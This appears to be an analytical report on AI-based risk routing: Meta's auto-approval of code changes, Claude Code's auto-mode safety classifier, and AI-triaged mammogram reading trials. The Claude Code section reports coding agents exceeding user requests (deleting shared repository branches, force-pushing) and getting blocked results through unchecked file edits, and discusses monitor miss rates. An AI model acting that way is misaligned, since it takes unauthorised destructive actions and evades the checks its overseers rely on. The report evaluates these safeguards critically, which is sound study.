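A language model then examines the code itself, checking whether each edit fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, adding tests or reformatting. It also looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural changes. It approves a change only if every edit fits a safe category and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that level of confidence turn out to be sound, which matters because many models' stated confidence is unreliable.

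This step can correct errors in a simple risk score. Abreu and colleagues point out that a change that only adds comments can't cause an incident, but the logistic regression might still flag it for touching a file with a bad history. The AI reviewer can also find a bug in a file with a clean history.

Automated builds and tests must also pass. A bot-written change that passes the AI checks lands after its delay unless a person rejects it first. A change that fails any stage goes to human review.

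| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | AI reviewer checks each change? | Extra conditions | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | Approved codemod | Vet the codemod once |
| Codemod using a language model | P20 | Yes | Vetted set-up | Can reject during the delay |
| RACER runbook | P50 if trusted, otherwise P20 | Yes | Clean 60-day record, daily cap | Can reject during the delay |
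| Human author | P5 | Yes | Author's role, tenure and on-call team | Review after landing, unless RADAR waives it |

Human-written changes go through two rounds. If a change passes the first, called Verification, its author can land it at once and a colleague reads it afterwards. If it also passes the second, called Approval, it can skip the later reading. Approval's criteria are stricter, but Adams and colleagues don't publish them. A change's author can always ask for an ordinary review instead.

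The threshold is probably stricter for human authors because a runbook repeats the same narrow job, so its record is a good guide to its next change, while a person's next change could be almost anything. Human authors can also ship immediately, with no waiting period in which someone could object.

Each part of the company can adjust the default thresholds. One organisation has loosened its threshold for bots so much that the risk score effectively no longer filters them, which leaves the AI reviewer as the main safeguard against a bad change.

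### What the reported rates cover

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. It reviewed about 25,000 on its busiest day. Adams and colleagues report that these changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

Both rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't land. Some of those presumably went to a human reviewer, and some may never have landed. If none of them was reverted or caused an incident, the changes RADAR landed would have about 54% of the comparison revert rate instead of 33%, and 1/31 of the comparison incident rate instead of 1/50. Both differences would still be large, but the one in revert rates would be much less impressive.

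Adams and colleagues don't break down the changes by source. The system reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day, while RACER was landing only about 3,000 a week at the time, so most must have come from codemods and human authors. If they came mainly from codemods with fixed rules, the low incident rate is weak evidence that AI-written code can go unreviewed.

### How much of the gap is selection

Even with perfect records, comparing RADAR's changes with other changes wouldn't show whether skipping review is safe. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reviews them.

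Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes, of which 20 would cause an incident. A score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the bad ones puts 12 of the 20 into a group of 1,000 and leaves 8 among the other 9,000. The incident rate is 1.2% in the flagged group and 0.089% in the rest, so the flagged group's rate is 13.5 times as high:

(0.60 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.90) = 13.5

That difference exists before the company changes its review process. Now suppose it stops reviewing the 9,000 unflagged changes and their incidents double, from 8 to 16. Their incident rate is 0.18%, still less than a sixth of the flagged group's. A manager who compared the two groups would conclude that skipping review was safe, although it had caused eight more incidents.

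Abreu and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this calculation for Meta. With the language model, the riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of incidents and the safer half contained 11.5%, so the safer half's incident rate was about one eighth of the riskier half's. With the logistic regression, the safer half's rate was between a sixth and a fifth of the riskier half's.

So at a P50 threshold, the score alone would make RADAR's changes look five to eight times safer. Adams and colleagues report a factor of 50. The rest of the difference could arise because many changes have to meet the stricter P20 or P5 thresholds, the rules exclude sensitive code, and the AI reviewer favours edits that are unlikely to break anything, such as changes to comments. The AI reviewer may also catch real errors, which would be a benefit rather than a selection effect. The published data can't separate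 these effects. A statistical test in the paper shows that the difference is too large to be chance, but selection would also produce a large and reliable difference.

Another problem is that Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from 2022 and 2023, when someone normally reviewed each change before it went out. A low score therefore means that similar changes rarely caused incidents after review. If reviewers were regularly catching mistakes in one type of change, that type would look safe in the data but become riskier once the reviews stopped. Later versions of the score may include data on unreviewed changes, which would reduce the problem for the types of change that RADAR already lets through.

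### The case that reviewers wouldn't have helped

Adams and colleagues give one piece of direct evidence on this in a footnote. They report that experts examined every incident by hand, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the problems.

If so, it is better evidence than the factor of 50, because it concerns what review would have changed. Faults usually look easier to spot in hindsight, so one might have expected the experts to find at least a few that a reviewer should have caught. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided. If the ordinary incident rate were still 0.17%, one fiftieth of it would be about 18 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 changes. The footnote also covers only incidents, so reviewers might still have prevented some of the reverts.

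Adams and colleagues call their estimates observational and say they can't establish cause and effect. They list most of the problems in their section on threats to validity. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the eligibility rules changed during the rollout. Developers can fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident, and some reverts are only precautions. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident. Meta also has extensive automated testing and releases changes gradually, so a company without those safeguards might get worse results from the same rules.

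The paper's conclusions are less careful. Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues say this increased automatic approvals without making the code less safe. But they report an approval rate only for after the change (60.31%), and they give revert and incident rates only for the whole set of code changes, so a reader can't compare the two periods. The score ranks the newly eligible code changes as riskier than the ones already allowed, so some increase in incidents would be expected, though it might well have been too small to matter.

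They also argue that less human review has not yet done much harm to knowledge sharing among engineers, who learn about each other's code by reviewing it. They cite their own network analysis, but the paper doesn't include one.

### A reduction of more than 100%

Adams and colleagues say that RADAR reduces the median time to close by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean something else.

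It could mean that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long to close as RADAR changes, which would be a reduction of about 70%. DX's *What are code reviews even for* uses this interpretation. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. Adams and colleagues don't give the formula or the two medians, so we can't tell which they meant.

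The other time figure, median review wall time, is easier to interpret and covers both waiting and reviewing. It was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. This is a much smaller drop than 70%, which suggests that much of the time saved was outside the review itself. For example, a bot can revise its code at any hour, while a human author might not get to it until the next morning. This is only a guess, though, because the medians for separate stages don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole process.

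Selection also affects these figures, because small routine changes probably get through review faster than others even when people review them. Adams and colleagues describe a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how review times changed in a group that got RADAR with how they changed in a group that didn't. That could remove much of the selection effect. But the results are labelled only as RADAR changes against human-reviewed ones, and Adams and colleagues say they don't provide the full model.

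### Similar systems at other companies

Companies differ widely in how much they let AI decide. Uber's AI reviewer analyses more than 90% of about 65,000 code changes a week, but its job is to write comments. At the other extreme, the software company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026).

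The web-hosting company Vercel offers a better comparison because its system is closer to RADAR. A language model labels each change in one large codebase as high or low risk, and only high-risk changes need human approval (*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Changes that touch 100 or more files always count as high risk. Before starting, the company set conditions for ending the experiment, including a revert rate above three times its usual 1.7%.

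None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review were reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. Because both groups had the same label, this comparison avoids much of the selection that affects Meta's. Some probably remains, because review was optional and engineers may have asked for it when they were unsure of their work. There were also only two reverts, and if review had no effect, both would still fall in the reviewed group almost one time in five. Vercel puts the upper limit for the unreviewed group's revert rate at 0.6%, above the reviewed group's 0.39%, so skipping review could still be somewhat worse.

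The risk label can also be wrong. The model marks 92% of security-related changes as high risk, so the other 8% could skip human review unless another rule requires it.

Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at the messaging company Customer.io. That is too few changes to be very reassuring, because incidents are rare. If Customer.io had the 0.17% incident rate from Meta's 2023 data, 500 ordinary changes would cause no incidents about 43% of the time, though the two companies may define incidents differently.

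Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of the company's changes without a human reviewer. The revert rate was 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. But these rates are grouped by who wrote the code, so they don't show the effect of skipping human review. Intercom also says that agents are involved in more than 93% of its changes. If the remaining 7% or so are the human-written ones, they are probably unusual jobs that engineers had a reason to do themselves.

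The time savings are easier to believe, although companies often change several things at once. Ona let the AI review tool it sells approve changes that met six conditions, such as changing fewer than 1,000 lines and not touching login code. A person still had to merge them. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. The number of merged changes tripled, but engineers had also started splitting their work into smaller changes, so the work they finished probably grew by less. Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, and Stark gives no revert or incident rates.

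Auto-approval is also supposed to give reviewers more time for risky changes, and there is some evidence that it does. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Something similar seems to have happened at the software company Assembled. Wang (2026), its technology chief, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that engineers merged large changes at 3.5 times the earlier rate, even though the automatic reviewer generally didn't approve those.

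It is less clear whether reviewers use the extra time to look more closely. Vercel's reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, but the system had also begun posting a warning on those changes, which may have prompted the concerns. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with barely a look stayed at about 12%. Only one rollback during the experiment was linked to an incident. The model had correctly marked that change as high risk, and a person had then approved it.

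## Screening a coding agent's actions instead of asking the user about each one

Meta's system checks a code change after it is finished. A coding agent can do damage before then because it runs commands on a developer's computer, and some commands delete files, publish data or alter live systems. Coding agents therefore often show a permission prompt, which describes the next action and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally showed one before every file edit and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The user had to review nearly every action while the agent waited.

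People who answer dozens of these prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rise could also come from better agents or a different mix of users.

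Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a job, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

Many users avoid the prompts, which is the clearer sign of trouble. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Some of these users may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which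 experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

### How auto mode routes an action

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action. Anthropic tuned it mainly to stop agents that go beyond what the user asked or misjudge what an action will affect. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository.

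Each action goes through these steps in order:

1. Claude Code compares the action with a list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and with the user's own rules. Actions that match the list or a rule allowing them run at once. Very broad rules, like the Python one above, stop applying while auto mode is on.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
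3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a fast classifier that answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast classifier flags an action, the same model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears it or blocks it.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

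Anthropic has since added exceptions, such as sending edits to certain protected files to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. The last step also works only if a user is there to answer. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally stopped when it reached the limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to approve an action it should block. When Anthropic tried including explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on dangerous cases. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

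### What the slower classifier gains and loses

Anthropic tested the fast classifier alone and then both together.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast classifier alone | Both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
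| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower classifier examines only the actions the fast one has flagged, so it can remove blocks but never add any. It could therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses, and the test measured the size of both changes.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the slower classifier prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. Most of those false alarms would just make the agent try again, but they would count toward the limit of twenty blocks. A session would reach that limit, and the user would go back to answering prompts, after about 235 harmless actions with the fast classifier alone and about 5,000 with both.

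The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 cases. A rate of 17% means about nine misses, and its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, is

√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

Taking two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of about 7% to 27% for the true rate. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 9% to 30%.

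No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6% (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so the figure may be an average over repeated runs. Either way, the slower classifier cleared five or six dangerous actions that the fast one had flagged.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast classifier, which may therefore do worse on new ones.

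In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. The request is related to that action but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

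Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who read each one carefully.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

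The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of those. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They therefore added little protection beyond auto mode, at least when they had to answer every prompt.

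Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a change in the mix of testers, since people who approve without reading get through prompts faster and may have made up more of the later group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared.

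Asking the user is much harder to justify when the catch rate is low. In the earlier cost example, review was justified once the chance of error reached 2.5%. That threshold would rise to 14.7% at a catch rate of 13.6%, and to 40% at a catch rate of 5%. These thresholds aren't realistic for Claude Code, because a permission prompt costs far less than a full code review, but halving the catch rate doubles the threshold whatever the costs.

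With more than a thousand testers, a gap this large can't be due to chance, but it is less clear whether it exists in ordinary work. The testers may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier has most trouble when it is unclear what the user authorised.

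The study also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% figure from March makes such overblocking unlikely, but it comes from other data and probably from an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and no outside group seems to have repeated the study. Responding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

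### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison is closer to real work than the tester study, but it has two larger weaknesses.

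First, users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where an agent can do more damage, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode lets agents work longer without pausing, and longer sessions have more chances to go wrong, which would have the opposite effect.

Second, the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have slightly more harm overall despite its lower percentage. This would require auto-mode sessions to be flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That may be unlikely, but Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates needed to rule it out.

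The evidence on time is weaker. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but people who turn on auto mode may have been more productive already. The figure also doesn't measure how much time they saved by answering fewer permission prompts, and colleagues may have to review the extra pull requests.

### Outside tests and a wider default

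*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its 128 test requests had a clear aim but left the target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because agents could get the same result through project file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions the classifier did evaluate, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

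Ji and colleagues say that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their requests ambiguous. That seems right, but vague requests are common in real work. A team whose developers give brief instructions should probably expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with other companies' models. They found harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. Their set-up differs from the product Anthropic ships.

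Anthropic has kept extending auto mode, though outside evidence remains limited. On August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise and API users still started with manual approval at first, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Later versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this in November and lists exceptions for unattended runs and for organisations using the US health-privacy configuration. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

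Because different plans switched at different times, Anthropic could compare harm across all sessions before and after each switch. This would remove much of the bias from users choosing their own mode, although other product changes could still affect the result.

For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Users can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before particular commands, such as those that release software, without bringing back every prompt. Telling the agent in conversation to wait for approval is less reliable. Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose that instruction when Claude Code condenses a long session, but a rule that blocks the command outright stays in force.

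## Giving high-risk mammograms two readers and the rest one

Meta's and Anthropic's systems let some code changes and commands through with no human check. Breast screening programmes have tried a more cautious rule, in which a radiologist still reads every mammogram and an AI risk score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too. The evidence for this rule is also better, because Swedish researchers tested it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

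European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). They can clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or take a hard case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Most women screened don't have cancer, so most second readings only confirm that nothing is wrong. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

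### How the trial set the number of readers

In the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The final analysis covers 105,915 of them. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants closely resemble the people who normally attend screening. The radiologists knew which group's mammograms they were reading, but the women didn't know which group they were in. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

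A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program failed to score 0.7% of the mammograms, and these got the usual two readers.

The table shows how many cancers radiologists found at each level of risk among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
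|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| No score | Two | 306 | 0 | – |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers. If the trial had also given women with scores of 8 and 9 a second reader, it would have covered another 12% of the cancers, but the saving in readings would have fallen from 44% to about 37%.

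However, the table leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed, and a lone reader who knows the score is low might miss more cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same Transpara version in which only 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, had a score of 10. More than half of them would therefore have had a single reader under MASAI's rule.

### More cancers from fewer readings

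Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report these results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
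| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in that group and found 76 more cancers, so it had only seven more false positives.

The 44% saving is in the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings. Nobody measured how long the readings took. Lång and colleagues estimated that the first phase of the trial saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming a rate of 50 readings an hour.

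Still, the saving in hours was probably similar. The average reading in the AI group would have had to take 79% longer to cancel it out. PRAIM, a German study, did time its AI-supported readings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If each reading of MASAI's single-read and double-read mammograms took 39 and 67 seconds respectively, the rule would save about 44% of hours and 46% of readings, excluding consensus meetings. The two figures are close because the rule, unlike auto-approval, removes one reading from nearly every mammogram and not just from the easiest ones.

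The rule can't save much more than this, because giving every mammogram just one reader would still leave half the readings. The count also leaves out follow-up tests for the extra women recalled.

### Separating the routing from the marks

Removing the second reader shouldn't, by itself, increase cancer detection, so the AI group's higher detection rate must have come from something else. MASAI also changed several other things.

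Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas, after first reading the mammogram without them. The trial's instructions were to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but radiologists used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores because they expected them to look harder when they knew cancer was more likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when it was less likely. (A later section covers how rare errors affect attention.) MASAI therefore measured the combined effect of routing, scores, marks and recall instructions. Separating the effect of routing from the rest would take at least two more groups, one with AI help and two readers for everyone, and another with AI routing but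 no scores or marks shown.

By a rough estimate, the routing missed three or four cancers that a second reader would have found. If a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, giving everyone in the AI group a single reader would have missed about 23. If those cancers had the same mix of risk scores as the ones radiologists found, about 15% of them would have been in the single-reader group. Three or four is small compared with the 76 extra cancers found, but the true number could be higher, because second readers may be most useful for subtle cancers, which the AI may also score too low.

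The benefit of showing radiologists the AI's results is harder to estimate. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. This is consistent with MASAI's marks and scores accounting for much of its increase in cancers found, although the two studies used different software. A programme that adopts MASAI's routing without the marks shouldn't count on finding 29% more cancers, and could find fewer than before.

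### Interval cancers as a test of quality

A higher detection rate can mean that radiologists are reading better, or that they are finding more cancers that would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a stronger test of reading quality. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and they are the closest equivalent in screening to an error that reviewers miss. Researchers can also count them among women whom no radiologist recalled, which avoids much of the verification bias that affects counts of errors found by reviewers.

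Deaths from breast cancer would be an even better measure. But screening trials can take decades, so researchers look for earlier outcomes to use instead (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024, *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. These rates work out to about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

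MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method wasn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the AI group passed. The data are still compatible with an increase of up to 18%, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41), and its confidence interval includes no change, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced them. A summary on the science news site Scimex, *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*, nevertheless presents the difference as an established reduction. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48).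 These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The 20% margin allows a larger decline in reading quality than the figure suggests, because many interval cancers aren't reading errors. Some grow quickly after a normal mammogram, and others don't show up on the image. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 119 cases from a Swiss programme and found visible signs in only 31% of the earlier mammograms. If that share held in Sweden, and worse reading caused a 20% rise in interval cancers, readers would be missing about 64% more visible cancers (0.20 ÷ 0.31). MASAI's result leans towards fewer interval cancers, so a rise that large is unlikely, but a programme that copies the margin should know that it allows one.

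Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity, which is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI, and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it.

This difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Any harmless cancers found at screening would raise sensitivity without helping patients.

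### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Random assignment should have produced two groups with nearly the same number of cancers, but after follow-up, the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the double-reading group about 355. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. The other 65 or so could be cancers that were still undetected in the double-reading group and would be found at the next screening or later. Some of the gap could also be due to chance or to overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death.

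In overdiagnosis, unlike a false positive, the woman does have cancer, but treatment can only harm her. Nobody can tell which cases these are. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of how common they are, ranging from about 10% to more than 50% depending on the method.

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered. Of these 76 cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 12 more high-grade cancers of the main in situ type but no more low-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group.

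This answer is fair for in situ cancers, but less so for invasive ones. Among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100. Those 33 extra tumours account for more than half of the increase in invasive cancers, and low-grade tumours tend to grow slowly. Finding some of them early may spare women harsher treatment, but others may never have needed treatment.

The next round of screening should help settle this. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time, especially advanced ones. If they don't, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI reports directly measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

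### Larger studies without random assignment

PRAIM was much bigger than MASAI, with 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. But two radiologists still read every mammogram, so PRAIM tested AI assistance rather than a change in the number of readers.

The AI tagged some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

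Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Even so, the alerts are further evidence that AI assistance can raise detection without any change in routing.

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI software and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used it for the mammograms tagged as normal and went back to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, given who read them and how the AI had tagged them.

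The correction makes a big difference. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of only 8%. Recalls were higher with AI before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). A check that looked for an effect where none should exist found almost nothing, which supports the method. But the correction can't account for factors that the data didn't record. At least one author is also affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

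PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The study was published before its follow-up on interval cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the mammograms tagged as normal. Readings would fall by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still be 16.7% above the comparison group's. But radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group, or one in about 7,700, and those women would have been given a clear result. Meta uses this kind of auto-approval for code, but PRAIM only simulated it.

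*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 17% more cancers found, 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives. It doesn't name the country, but the figures appear to come from Danish data comparing screening before and after AI was introduced.

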